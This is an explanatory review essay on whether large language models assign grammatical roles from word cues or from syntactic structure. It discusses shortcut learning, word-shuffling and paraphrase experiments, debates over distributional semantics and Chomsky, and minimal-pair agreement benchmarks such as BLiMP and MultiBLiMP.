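# Lexical Cues Versus Syntactic Structure in Large Language Models

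## What the dispute is about and the terms it needs

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, and only their grammar shows who bit whom. Large language models are programs that learn from text to predict words, and nearly all current models are transformers, a type of neural network. Researchers disagree about how these models interpret sentences. Some think the models rely mainly on which words are present and which words usually occur together. Others think the models also work out the grammatical structure and follow it even when the words alone suggest a different meaning. The disagreement is hard to settle because both methods produce the same interpretation of most text.

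### What averaging throws away

Suppose a program stores every word as a vector of two numbers:

the = (1, 1), dog = (4, 2), bit = (2, 6), man = (7, 0)

The model represents a sentence by averaging the vectors of its words. For "the dog bit the man", the first numbers in the vectors add up to 1 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 7 = 15 and the second numbers to 1 + 2 + 6 + 1 + 0 = 10. Dividing by five words gives (3, 2). For "the man bit the dog", the sums are 1 + 7 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 15 and 1 + 0 + 6 + 1 + 2 = 10, so the average is again (3, 2). No later calculation on (3, 2) can recover who did the biting. Using thousands of numbers per word, or choosing them better, would not help, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

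The program could still do well on many sentences. It could learn that the dog does the chewing when it is given "dog", "chewed" and "bone" in any order. This is a lexical cue, which is information that comes from the words in a sentence, however they are arranged. Lexical cues can be subtler than a rule that living things act and objects do not. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, give the example of "map", "baffled" and "traveler". Travelers act more often than maps do, but the map is more likely to be the subject of this verb, which a reader can see only by considering all three words together.

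### Roles and structure

Linguists call the part that a participant plays in an event its thematic role. The two roles that matter most here are the agent, who acts, and the patient, who is acted on. These roles are distinct from grammatical subject and object. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the pair "the tiger punched the panther" and "the tiger was punched by the panther". The tiger is the subject of both sentences, but it is the agent in the first and the patient in the second.

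Syntactic structure is the set of grammatical relations and groupings among the words of a sentence. It includes relations such as subject and object, and units such as the relative clause in "the dog that the man owns". Word order is only evidence about structure. In the tiger example, a reader has to combine the order of the nouns with the passive form of the verb to tell who punched whom. The content words (tiger, punched, panther) name things and events, and are the same in both sentences. Function words mainly mark grammar, as "was" and "by" do in the passive sentence. Some grammatical patterns, which linguists call constructions, also carry a meaning of their own. "She sneezed the napkin off the table" describes the napkin moving, though "sneeze" is not ordinarily a verb of moving things.

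In a reversible sentence, either participant could plausibly be the agent, so only syntax settles the roles. The term is common in research on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. *The Neurofunctional Correlates of Morphosyntactic and Thematic Impairments in Aphasia*, a review of that research, contrasts a boy eating an apple with a man and a woman hugging. General knowledge fixes the roles in the first case, even for a patient who cannot analyse the grammar, but not in the second. The review also describes a "first noun bias", the habit of taking the first noun as the agent, which gives the right answer for "the woman is hugging the man" but the wrong one for the passive.

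### Distribution and shortcuts

A distributional regularity is a statistical pattern in which words or word sequences occur near one another in text. The distributional hypothesis is the idea that such patterns reveal meaning. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) traces one version of it to the linguist Zellig Harris, who argued in 1954 that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" share nearly all their surroundings in text, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some. The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", though he counted the speakers' social situation as part of that company.

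Some regularities work as shortcuts, which are rules that give the right answer on most data without tracking what the task is about. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two, and the network learned to use location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Rules based on the outline, the number of white pixels and the location all fitted the original data equally well, so more pictures of the same kind could not have shown which rule the network had learned. For thematic roles, "whichever noun is more often an agent is the agent here" and "the first noun is the agent" are both shortcuts of this sort.

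### Syntax is also learned from text

Developers do not build an English grammar into large language models. A model learns whatever syntax it has by predicting text, and it learns that dogs chew bones from the same text in the same way. The dispute contrasts shallow word statistics with abstract structure. A learner could extract either from the distribution of words, so it would be wrong to contrast statistics with grammar.

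An example from *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) illustrates the difference. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" form a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one controlled respect, here the form of the verb. A program that counts pairs of neighbouring words can use only "cabinet" to predict the verb, and a singular noun favours "is". Counting runs of three or four words does no better, because "keys" is four words before the verb. A verb agrees with the main noun of its subject, however many words come between them, and this pattern gives "are" every time. It is also a fact about distribution, but it concerns subjects and verbs in general rather than particular neighbouring words.

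Some linguists deny that a text predictor could ever learn syntax. In a commentary published with Futrell and Mahowald's article, Johan Bolhuis and three co-authors describe language models as probabilistic models of "flattened" strings of words, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures that determine meaning. In their reply to the commentators, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) call this line of thought the String Statistics Strawman. It starts from Noam Chomsky's 1957 demonstration that simple word-sequence statistics cannot separate the grammatical "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from a scrambled version, and it concludes that nothing trained on strings can represent grammar. That doesn't follow, because people learn language from sound and still represent more than sounds. A model can also be both statistical and hierarchical, as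 a probabilistic context-free grammar is when it attaches a probability to each rule for building phrases out of smaller phrases. This reply rebuts the claim that models could not have syntax, but whether a particular model does is, as Futrell and Mahowald say, an empirical question.

Recent experiments show why "pattern matching" is too loose a description to settle the dispute. In Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, language models made sense of passages in which nonsense strings had replaced most or all of the content words, so the models had to get much of the meaning from function words, word endings and word order. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, gave models descriptions of invented languages, without any example sentences, and asked for text in them. The rules went against familiar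 English patterns, so a system following only those patterns should have produced incorrect output. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed the instructions. The models included GPT-4o, OLMo, Qwen and a base version of Llama. The result counts against the idea that a model's output depends only on word co-occurrence, though it concerns instruction-following in general, not syntax specifically. Zimmerman and colleagues also see a range from concrete to abstract patterns, with no sharp line between them.

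### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each. It also needs their positions, and one way to supply them is to add numbers that stand for first place, second place and so on. In the example above, adding (0, 1) to the first word, (0, 2) to the second and so on up to (0, 5) changes the average from (3, 2) to (3, 5) for both sentences. Position helps only if the model combines it with the words before averaging.

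Attention heads do that combining. For each token, a head scores the other tokens it has access to, using their current vectors and positions. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, then adds information from the other tokens to the token's vector in proportion to those weights. Suppose a head adds the vector of the nearest preceding noun to each verb's vector. In "the dog bit the man", the vector for "bit" becomes (2, 6) + (4, 2) = (6, 8). In "the man bit the dog", it becomes (2, 6) + (7, 0) = (9, 6). The two sentences now have different averages, (3.8, 2.4) and (4.4, 2.0). A head this simple would pick the wrong noun in "the dog that chased the man bit the boy", where the nearest noun before "bit" is "man" but the subject is "dog". Much of the research is about whether the heads in trained models track grammatical relations or only how close words are to each other.

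A transformer stacks many layers, each with several heads and a step that then processes every token separately. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Denning and colleagues list the sizes of the models they studied. BERT, from 2018, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and 768 numbers in each hidden state. The smallest Llama 2, from 2023, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

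BERT learned by masked-word prediction, in which the training program hides some words and the model fills them in from the text on both sides. GPT-2, Llama and most current systems learned by next-word prediction, and their heads can only use earlier tokens. In these models, the hidden state of "dog" is the same in "the dog bit the man" and "the dog was bitten by the man", because the verb comes after it. An experimenter who wants one vector for a whole sentence therefore uses the last token's hidden state or the average of all the tokens' hidden states.

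These sentence vectors provide some of the best recent evidence that shared words can outweigh shared meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested models on triplets of a sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the sentence but means something else. A model passes a triplet if the vectors for the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor's. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 failed some triplets at every depth, though less often in later layers, and instruction tuning did not eliminate the failures. Embedding models, which are trained to place similar meanings close together, still struggled when the distractor changed only an attribute or a relation, such as who is subject and who is object. However, distance compares whole vectors, so a sentence's vector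 can be close to the distractor's and still encode the subject and object roles in a few of its numbers.

### Kinds of model

A base model has learned only to predict text. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, points out that such models are poor at conversation, and that the public ignored GPT-3 but adopted ChatGPT, its fine-tuned successor. Experimenters usually test a base model by measuring the probabilities it assigns to words, often expressed as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability. Surprisal from a base model can distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences even though, as Lupyan notes, the same model appears unable to identify which are grammatical when asked directly.

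An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests, often with human ratings of its answers. Denning and colleagues excluded such models because they wanted to know what word prediction alone teaches, and human ratings add a different kind of information. A reasoning model has learned, usually through rewards for correct final answers, to work through a problem at length before it answers. Asked who chewed whom, it can write that "bone" is the subject and the verb is active, then use that text to work out the answer. This shows that the model can apply grammar deliberately, but it is little evidence of how the model's layers process an ordinary sentence without such written steps. Zimmerman and colleagues ran Qwen with and without this extended thinking and treated the two as separate systems.

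### Encoding, using, prevailing

This literature often conflates three questions. The first is whether a model encodes syntactic structure, meaning that its hidden states contain it. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier or mapping trained to read a property, such as a syntactic tree, from hidden states. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, covers 147 studies that used one. The second question is whether the model uses the structure. A successful probe does not answer this, because information can be present without affecting anything. Researchers instead use an intervention, a deliberate change to the internal states made to see whether the output changes.

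The remaining question is whether a model follows syntactic structure when lexical cues conflict with it. A model could succeed on the first two questions, encoding that "bone" is the subject in "the bone chewed the dog" and using that to choose a singular or plural verb, and still answer that the dog did the chewing. Denning and colleagues make the related point that, in people, assigning roles appears to be separable from syntactic processing itself.

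Answering the third question requires conflict items, which are test sentences whose words suggest one reading while their syntax requires another, such as "the onion chopped the chef". Mahowald and colleagues found that the words alone settle the roles in roughly 85 to 90 percent of the clauses they sampled. In those clauses, a system that ignored syntax would give the same answer as one that obeyed it, so collecting more of them would not help. In reversible sentences, the words favor neither reading, so syntax has nothing to overcome. The table compares the agent that two simple rules would pick with the correct one.

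| Sentence | Correct agent | By words alone | By "first noun acts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog chewed the bone | dog | dog | dog |
| The tiger punched the panther | tiger | undecided | tiger |
| The tiger was punched by the panther | panther | undecided | tiger |
| The bone chewed the dog | bone | dog | bone |
| The dog was chewed by the bone | bone | dog | dog |

The last sentence is the only one for which both rules give the wrong answer. A correct answer on an active conflict item shows that something other than the meanings of the words determined it, but that may be only the order of the nouns. Current models interpret many conflict items correctly when asked, so the harder question is how they do it. Wrong answers are also difficult to interpret. People sometimes assume that an odd sentence is a mistake and read it as the more likely one. A model that answers "the dog" when asked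 what did the chewing in "the bone chewed the dog" may have missed the syntax, or it may have registered the syntax and chosen the more plausible event.

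## How much a text predictor can learn without syntax

If words alone determine the roles in roughly 85 to 90 percent of clauses, a text predictor could learn a lot without syntax. That estimate comes mainly from experiments with people. Mahowald and colleagues took transitive clauses (those with a subject, a verb and an object) from English text and reduced each to its verb and the main nouns of its subject and object. They edited out endings that could reveal the grammar, put the two nouns in random order and asked participants to click on the "do-er" of the action. The practice item was "chewed bone dog".

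Across four versions of the English experiment, 309 people chose the right noun 88 to 90 percent of the time. Russian has flexible word order and marks subjects and objects mainly with case endings, but 79 speakers did nearly as well on Russian clauses without those endings, scoring 86.7 percent.

Accuracy varied with which nouns were animate. Participants did best when an animate subject acted on an inanimate object ("guys cooked food") and worst when the roles were reversed ("shops have owners"), where they often chose the wrong noun. Clauses with two animate nouns, such as "Petrarch meets Laura", were harder than clauses with two inanimate ones. Only about a tenth of the English clauses had two animate nouns, but such clauses include most statements about how people treat each other.

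Mahowald and colleagues then trained small neural networks on a similar task in 30 languages. The networks had to pick the subject using only the fastText vectors of the verb and the two nouns. Each word's vector is a list of 300 numbers learned from Wikipedia. Accuracy ranged from 65 percent on a Chinese corpus to 99 percent on a Hungarian one, with a median of 87 percent. The Hungarian score is partly due to grammar, because the words kept their case endings. Languages without case averaged 82 percent. Since a word's fastText vector is the same in every sentence, these scores measure fairly directly how well a classifier can identify subjects from word statistics without word order.

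One feature of the design lowers the estimate and another raises it. Mahowald and colleagues left out clauses with pronouns, which made up 85 percent of their English sample, and a pronoun such as "I" or "them" often reveals its own role. When they include those clauses, they estimate that English word order is redundant about 94.7 percent of the time. But the participants never had to find the three relevant words, because the researchers had extracted them from sentences with a known grammatical analysis. "The lawyer who the witness accused hired the detective" contains three people and two verbs, and a reader without syntax would have to work out which people go with which verb before asking who did what. The researchers say that their figures apply to single clauses and would not hold for all the relations in a long sentence.

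### What syntax is worth to a predictor

Training lowers a model's average surprisal, which researchers often measure in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose that words settle the roles in 90 percent of clauses and leave a coin toss in the other 10 percent. A predictor that ignores syntax then has an average uncertainty about the roles of

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 bit per clause.

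A predictor that gets the roles from syntax has no such uncertainty, so it saves 0.1 bit. Knowing the roles could save at most that much on later words, since the text after "the man bit the dog" depends only partly on who did the biting.

Syntax improves the prediction of any one sentence only slightly. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 gives "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵, a surprisal of 55 bits for four words. If syntax lowers surprisal by 0.1 bit per clause, the total reduction over a billion clauses is 100 million bits. This gain also pushes training toward the same change in the model each time, while most other differences between clauses average out. If the surprisal of a clause has a standard deviation of 10 bits, the average over N clauses has a standard error of 10/√N, which is 0.05 bit for 40,000 clauses. The gain from syntax is twice that,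 and the training text of a large model contains far more than 40,000 clauses. A small model may still not learn syntax if using the same parameters to store facts about words would lower its average surprisal further.

The figure of 90 percent is probably too generous to words. Participants with no idea of the answer would still be right half the time. If every clause were either settled or a coin toss, a score of 89 percent would mean that words settled only 78 percent of clauses, with lucky guesses on half of the other 22 percent. Syntax would then save 0.22 bit. If people were instead 89 percent sure about every clause, the uncertainty would be

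0.89 × log₂(1/0.89) + 0.11 × log₂(1/0.11) ≈ 0.5 bit.

The data look more like the all-or-nothing case. In the first English experiment, at least half of the items drew no wrong answers. On some clauses, though, accuracy is below 50%. A predictor that gives the wrong noun a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits when the right one appears, so misleading clauses affect training out of proportion to their number.

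Syntax also helps a predictor put words in the right order, as well as assign their roles. Given the three content words of a clause but no information about their order, a predictor would face six possible orders, or log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits of uncertainty. English subject-verb-object order removes most of this uncertainty in every clause, even where the order adds nothing to the meaning. Training therefore strongly favours learning English word order, but only much more weakly favours using it to override lexical cues.

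Mahowald and colleagues offer an explanation for why English keeps a strict word order even where it is redundant. They imagine a language that puts the subject first 70 percent of the time and the object first 30 percent, in a world where dogs bite men 99 times for every time a man bites a dog. Out of 100 bites, "man bit dog" would describe 0.7 bites by men and 29.7 bites by dogs, so a listener should conclude, at odds of about 42 to 1, that the dog did the biting. Speakers can report the unlikely event only if the order is reliable everywhere. Reliable order also helps a learner. The words alone reveal the agent in "the dog chewed the bone", so the clause is evidence about where English puts agents, and the learner can apply the same pattern to "the tiger punched the panther".

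Whether training finds the pattern may depend on what the model has to predict. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2018 study in which recurrent networks, an older type of neural network, learned to turn statements into questions using a rule based on the linear order of words. In 2025, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained models on the same data with a more realistic objective, and those models learned the hierarchical rule.

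### Shuffled words

If words usually suffice, a trained model should often give the same answer when its input is no longer grammatical. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT and two close relatives, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The models had received extra training on tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests on which such systems had recently passed the human score. For each task, the researchers kept the examples that a model got right, balanced the two possible answers so that guessing would score 50 percent, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example.

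On five of the six two-choice tasks, between 75 and 90 percent of the answers stayed correct. On the sixth, CoLA, in which models judge whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 50.7 percent because the models labelled most shuffled sentences unacceptable. The same kinds of network were thus highly sensitive to word order when the task required it, but mostly insensitive to it otherwise.

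Pham and colleagues also identified some of the shortcuts. In at least 60 percent of the film review examples, the single most important word was enough to predict the verdict. In a task about whether a passage answers a question, 15 of RoBERTa's 144 attention heads matched similar words in the question and the passage, regardless of their position. Switching off those heads cut accuracy from 100 to about 76 percent, while switching off 15 random heads cut it only to 97 percent.

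Pham and colleagues held that a system with real understanding should reject shuffled input or perform at chance on it. This is debatable, because someone who reads "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?" can reconstruct the question and answer it. Their test with swapped nouns is more informative, because the sentence stays grammatical but often changes meaning. When "How long did Phillips manage the Apollo missions?" became "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", a RoBERTa model's confidence that the same passage answered it remained at 99 percent.

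The researchers then trained RoBERTa to detect swapped words before training it on the tasks. Its sensitivity to order rose by half or more, but its average score improved by about one point at most, and on film reviews it fell slightly. Since tracking order improves scores so little, the benchmark is a poor test of whether a model can do it. These were small models from 2018 and 2019, each trained for a single task, so the percentages do not apply to current systems. Other researchers have trained models on shuffled text from the start, and average performance again dropped only slightly, which is also unsurprising given Mahowald and colleagues' counts.

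### Synonyms and paraphrases

More recently, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B, on benchmarks reworded in ways intended to keep the meaning. They made two new versions of each benchmark. For one, a language model replaced words with synonyms. For the other, a parser identified the parts of each sentence and a language model rearranged them, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one or "gave him the book" into "gave the book to him".

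| Benchmark | Average loss with synonyms | Average loss with new syntax |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 7.72 percentage points | 1.64 percentage points |
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 3.38 points of word overlap | 2.72 points of word overlap |
| AMEGA (clinical cases, scored out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on surface word patterns than on abstract grammatical structure. The measurements don't support that conclusion well, because a system that processes syntax perfectly should respond the same way to a sentence and a paraphrase that keeps its meaning. The next table uses "The tiger punched the panther" and the question of who attacked whom to compare a system that uses only the words with one that follows the syntax.

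| New sentence | Roles | Answer from words alone | Answer from syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panther was punched by the tiger | same | unchanged | unchanged |
| The panther punched the tiger | reversed | unchanged | reversed |
| The tiger walloped the panther | same | may change | may change |

Only reversing the roles distinguishes the two systems, and none of the syntactic edits in the experiment did that. Both systems keep their answer when the sentence is made passive. Using the synonym doesn't distinguish them either, because a system that follows syntax still has to know what "walloped" means.

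The large loss on MMLU also has a more ordinary explanation, which is that the synonym edits replaced technical terms in the answer options. In one example from the paper, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and the other options became "Equilibrium regulation", "Objective-establishing" and "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student might well hesitate over these. The syntactic version did not change the options. On SQuAD, where the researchers protected the answer from any change, the gap between the two kinds of edit was much smaller.

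Larger models also lost more accuracy when synonyms replaced words in MMLU questions, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop. Kostić and colleagues interpret this as greater fragility, but small models had less accuracy to lose. Llama 3.2 1B started at 25.7 percent, about chance level for four options, and dropped by 0.9 points. The study shows that benchmark scores depend on the exact choice of words, but it leaves open whether the models use syntax.

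### Form without meaning

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, however well it scores. In their thought experiment, which *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) discusses, an intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable that carries messages between two stranded people. The octopus learns to predict their replies well enough to impersonate one of them. But it has never encountered the things they write about, so it doesn't understand what they are saying.

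Suppose the octopus intercepts "the panther was punched by the tiger". From earlier exchanges it could have learned that the right reply to "who did the punching?" is the noun after "by". It would then assign the roles correctly without knowing what a tiger is. Bender and Koller may be correct that text alone cannot connect words to the world, but a text predictor could still learn syntax and use it to assign roles, so their argument is largely independent of the dispute over lexical cues.

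Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have also objected to the argument directly, responding that reference to things in the world is too crude a standard for meaning. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) goes further and treats both "grounded meaning" and "deep structure" as requirements of particular linguistic theories that critics impose on the models. It holds that models are imperfect because they model only language. But the paper's own view of language as a system of relations is also a theory, so a critic could make the same complaint about it. In their reply to commentators, Futrell and Mahowald note that many current models process images along with text and represent both in a shared vector space, so the premise that a model has access only to text is true of fewer and fewer models.

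In a commentary, Goodale and Mascarenhas defend formal semantics, the mathematical study of how the meanings of parts combine into the meaning of a sentence. Formal semantics treats content words as placeholders, so "every dog barked" and "every cat slept" receive the same analysis. Goodale and Mascarenhas see this as a virtue because it isolates the principles of combination. Futrell and Mahowald answer that if such principles are at the core of linguistic competence, researchers should be able to find them inside systems that have that competence. Finding them would be evidence of structure as distinct from word meaning, but so far this is a proposal for research.

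### Whether models bear on theories of grammar

Piantadosi (2024) makes the strongest claim for language models, arguing in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that they are genuine theories of language. Chomsky's generative tradition describes language with formal rules and holds that much of the ability to learn it is innate. Language models work through graded computations and memorised constructions, and in Piantadosi's view their success undermines strong claims of innateness.

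The linguist Roni Katzir replied in 2023 to an earlier version of the essay. *Non-native speakers of English or ChatGPT* (2024) summarises his objections, including one about the difference between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge, and performance, what the speaker manages on a given occasion. Most people stumble over "the rat the cat the dog chased bit escaped". With time they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat and the rat escaped, so they stumble because of limited memory, not ignorance of the rule. Katzir holds that language models do not separate competence from performance. He also points to universals, the patterns that recur across unrelated languages. Their existence is unexplained if learners have no bias towards them.

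Futrell and Mahowald accept part of the first objection. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, which makes it 64 times as likely as "The ancient crustaceans expired", because its words are more common. A string's probability therefore doesn't measure its grammaticality. But word frequency, length, memory and plausibility also affect people's judgments and reading times, so linguists compare minimal pairs and infer the underlying knowledge from them. Futrell and Mahowald see no reason why this method should fail for a neural network.

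Futrell and Mahowald reject both the idea that models make linguistic theory obsolete and the idea that models are irrelevant to it. Some commentators doubted that this was really a middle position. Others questioned whether we can learn anything from models' success at language, and compared neural networks to epicycles, the circles upon circles with which Ptolemy described the motions of the planets. With enough circles an astronomer can reproduce any path, so a good fit doesn't explain why planets move as they do. If neural networks can likewise approximate any pattern, their fit to English is equally uninformative. Futrell and Mahowald respond that what a network tends to learn matters more than what it could represent. Networks learn some patterns more readily than others, such as those in which related words stand close together, and these tendencies happen to suit human languages.

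If that reply is right, models should find some languages harder to learn than others, which experiments can test. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), a commentary by Bolhuis and his co-authors, argues that models learn impossible languages, whose rules no human language would use, just as well as real ones. It cites an experiment in which models did not distinguish normal English from English written backwards. Futrell and Mahowald point to a 2024 study they co-wrote, in which every impossible variant was harder for models to learn than English. They add that people in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately as the real one. Reversed text may also be a poor test of the preference Futrell and Mahowald have in mind, since reversing a sentence doesn't change the distances between its words.

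Sceptics have the weaker record of predicting what statistical models can learn. Futrell and Mahowald note that as late as 2015, a prominent review maintained that statistical methods could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" without built-in formal structure. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) concluded that models had learned hierarchical structure and abstract categories from text, at least for English. It adds that both models and people learn abstract rules imperfectly.

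How much such imperfections matter depends on one's view of grammar. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, argue that speakers rely on flexible constructions that vary with context and frequency, so a model that departs from a strict rule has not necessarily failed. The argument has some merit, but it makes the case for syntax in models harder to refute, since almost any error could pass for flexibility. Errors that people do not make would still count against a model.

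Even if researchers agreed that models have learned structure, they could still disagree about which theory deserves the credit. The commentator R. Thomas McCoy suggests that models may succeed because they have learned formal structures of the kind generative linguists describe. Capone and Lenci call language models the most advanced product of distributional semantics, the research built on the distributional hypothesis. Futrell and Mahowald think both could be true. The training method vindicates the distributional tradition, but what it produces inside a model is still an open question.

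### Tests made for people

Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, object to treating a model's test results as evidence of competence. Linguists designed their traditional tests for people. When a person accepts one sentence and rejects another, that choice can reveal competence because there is already good reason to think that the person has a grammar. Callegari and Simonsen argue that models, which acquire language by different means, have no competence in the human sense. A model may pass a grammar test without using grammar, just as an airplane flies without flapping its wings. The two authors would keep tests that measure performance but drop the conclusions about competence.

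Philip Resnik, another of Futrell and Mahowald's commentators, makes a similar point by imagining aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything ever written. He sees no reason to expect the mechanisms in their heads to correspond to ours. Futrell and Mahowald consider some convergence likely, because a hard problem may have few good solutions, but they think a different solution would also be worth studying. Dolphins find prey by echolocation and sharks by sensing electric fields, yet a dolphin studying how animals hunt could learn a good deal from a shark.

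The warning about human tests applies to failures as much as to successes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes "anthropocentric bias", the habit of dismissing an ability because a model does not show it in a recognisably human way. Comparisons can also be unfair when people get instructions and practice trials and the model gets neither. Lupyan gives an example from the debate over syntax. Critics took a model's failure to draw a sentence's tree in the style of one linguistic theory as proof that it lacked the principles of linguistic structure. Lupyan says his five-year-old is highly competent in English but cannot draw such a tree either.

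Callegari and Simonsen's objection is weaker against the narrower question of whether syntax can override lexical cues. An experimenter only has to compare a model's answers for "the tiger punched the panther" and "the panther punched the tiger", without assuming that the model knows English the way people do. The objection becomes serious when someone explains the correct answers by a grammar inside the model, because other mechanisms could produce the same answers.

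## Grammaticality tests on pairs of sentences

A string's probability depends on much besides its grammar, so researchers usually test a model's grammar on minimal pairs. A base model assigns each word a probability given the words before it. The experimenter adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over each sentence, and the model passes the pair if the grammatical sentence has the higher total. With invented numbers and base-2 logarithms, the calculation looks like this:

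| Part of the sentence | Version with "are" | Version with "is" |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | −30 | −30 |
| are / is | −3 | −5 |
| on the table | −6 | −6 |
| Total | −39 | −41 |

The model passes, and the difference of 2 means that it assigns the grammatical sentence 2² = 4 times the probability of the other. The words before the verb cancel out because both sentences share them. The model can pass even if both sentences are improbable, and it might have given "were" a higher probability than either verb. A benchmark score is the percentage of pairs that a model passes, so random guessing gives 50 percent.

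A model might get one pair right only because it gives one verb a higher probability whatever the subject, so experimenters test both singular and plural subjects. Futrell and Mahowald show such results for GPT-2, a model from 2019. It always gave "are" the higher probability after plural subjects, but gave "is" the higher probability after singular subjects in only 79 percent of cases. People produce the right verb in such sentences 85 percent of the time. However, "is" was always more probable after a singular subject than after a plural one, so the subject affected the verb's probability even when the wrong form was more probable.

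### Nouns that get in the way

In "the keys are on the table", agreeing with the subject and agreeing with the nearest noun give the same verb. An attractor is a noun that stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, as "cabinet" does in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table". The nearest noun now calls for "is" and the subject for "are". A rule based on the first noun would still work here, but it fails on some relative clauses:

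| Start of the sentence | Number of the next verb | By nearest noun | By first noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toy of the boy | singular | singular | singular |
| The toys of the boy | plural | singular | plural |
| The toys that the boy | singular | singular | plural |

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, applied this test to neural networks, using about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia. Their networks were LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network that reads one word at a time and updates a running memory. They first trained a small LSTM to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and it was wrong in 0.83 percent of cases. A network given only the nouns was wrong in 4.2 percent, so the nouns alone are enough to predict about 95 percent of ordinary agreement.

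The networks differed much more on sentences with attractors. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network made errors in about 6 percent of cases and the noun-only network in 46 percent. With four attractors, the full network's error rate was 17.6 percent and the noun-only network's was as high as 84 percent. However, the full network relied heavily on function words. With one attractor inside a relative clause, its error rate was 9.9 percent when a word such as "that" introduced the clause, but 25 percent without one, as in "the landmarks this article lists here are".

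Networks trained only to predict the next word did far worse. A large language model from Google, then among the best available, chose the wrong verb form in 28.5 percent of sentences with a single attractor. With four attractors, it did worse than a program that always chooses the singular. Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone was not enough to learn such dependencies, but later work overturned this conclusion after about two years.

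### Agreement in nonsense

Attractors don't remove every lexical cue. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) gives the example "the dogs playing in the neighborhood park bark". Parks and neighborhoods don't bark, so a model could find the subject from word meanings without analysing the sentence's structure.

In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) removed this cue by replacing the content words with random ones of the same grammatical type. The sentence about dogs might become "the ideas rowing in the lamp economy bark", in which no noun is a plausible subject. This also breaks up familiar word sequences. The researchers trained recurrent networks to predict words in English, Italian, Hebrew and Russian, then compared the networks' probabilities for the singular and plural forms.

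The networks did worse on nonsense sentences than on the originals, but not drastically worse, and in Italian they came close to human performance. Meaning had helped them, but they could handle most of the agreement without it. The results also showed that networks could learn more about agreement from word prediction than the 2016 experiments had suggested.

Tests on nonsense sentences did not establish that the networks had found the subject. A rule that copies the number of the first noun to every verb also works on many of these sentences, an objection that *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports. Removing lexical cues leaves shortcuts based on position, so a convincing test also has to include sentences in which the subject is neither the first noun nor the noun nearest the verb.

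### From one construction to many languages

*BLiMP* (2019), the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, extended the method to 12 areas of English grammar. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each set isolates one contrast, such as "those chairs" versus "those chair". Linguists wrote templates, a program filled them with words, and people checked the labels. Other researchers built similar collections for languages including Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Dutch.

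*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) covers 101 languages with 128,321 pairs of sentences. To create the pairs, a program took real sentences that linguists had annotated and changed the form of a verb or participle so that it no longer agreed with its subject. The program first had to check that the change was an error in that language. Turkish speakers, for example, often use a singular verb with a plural subject, so penalising a model for preferring the singular would be a mistake.

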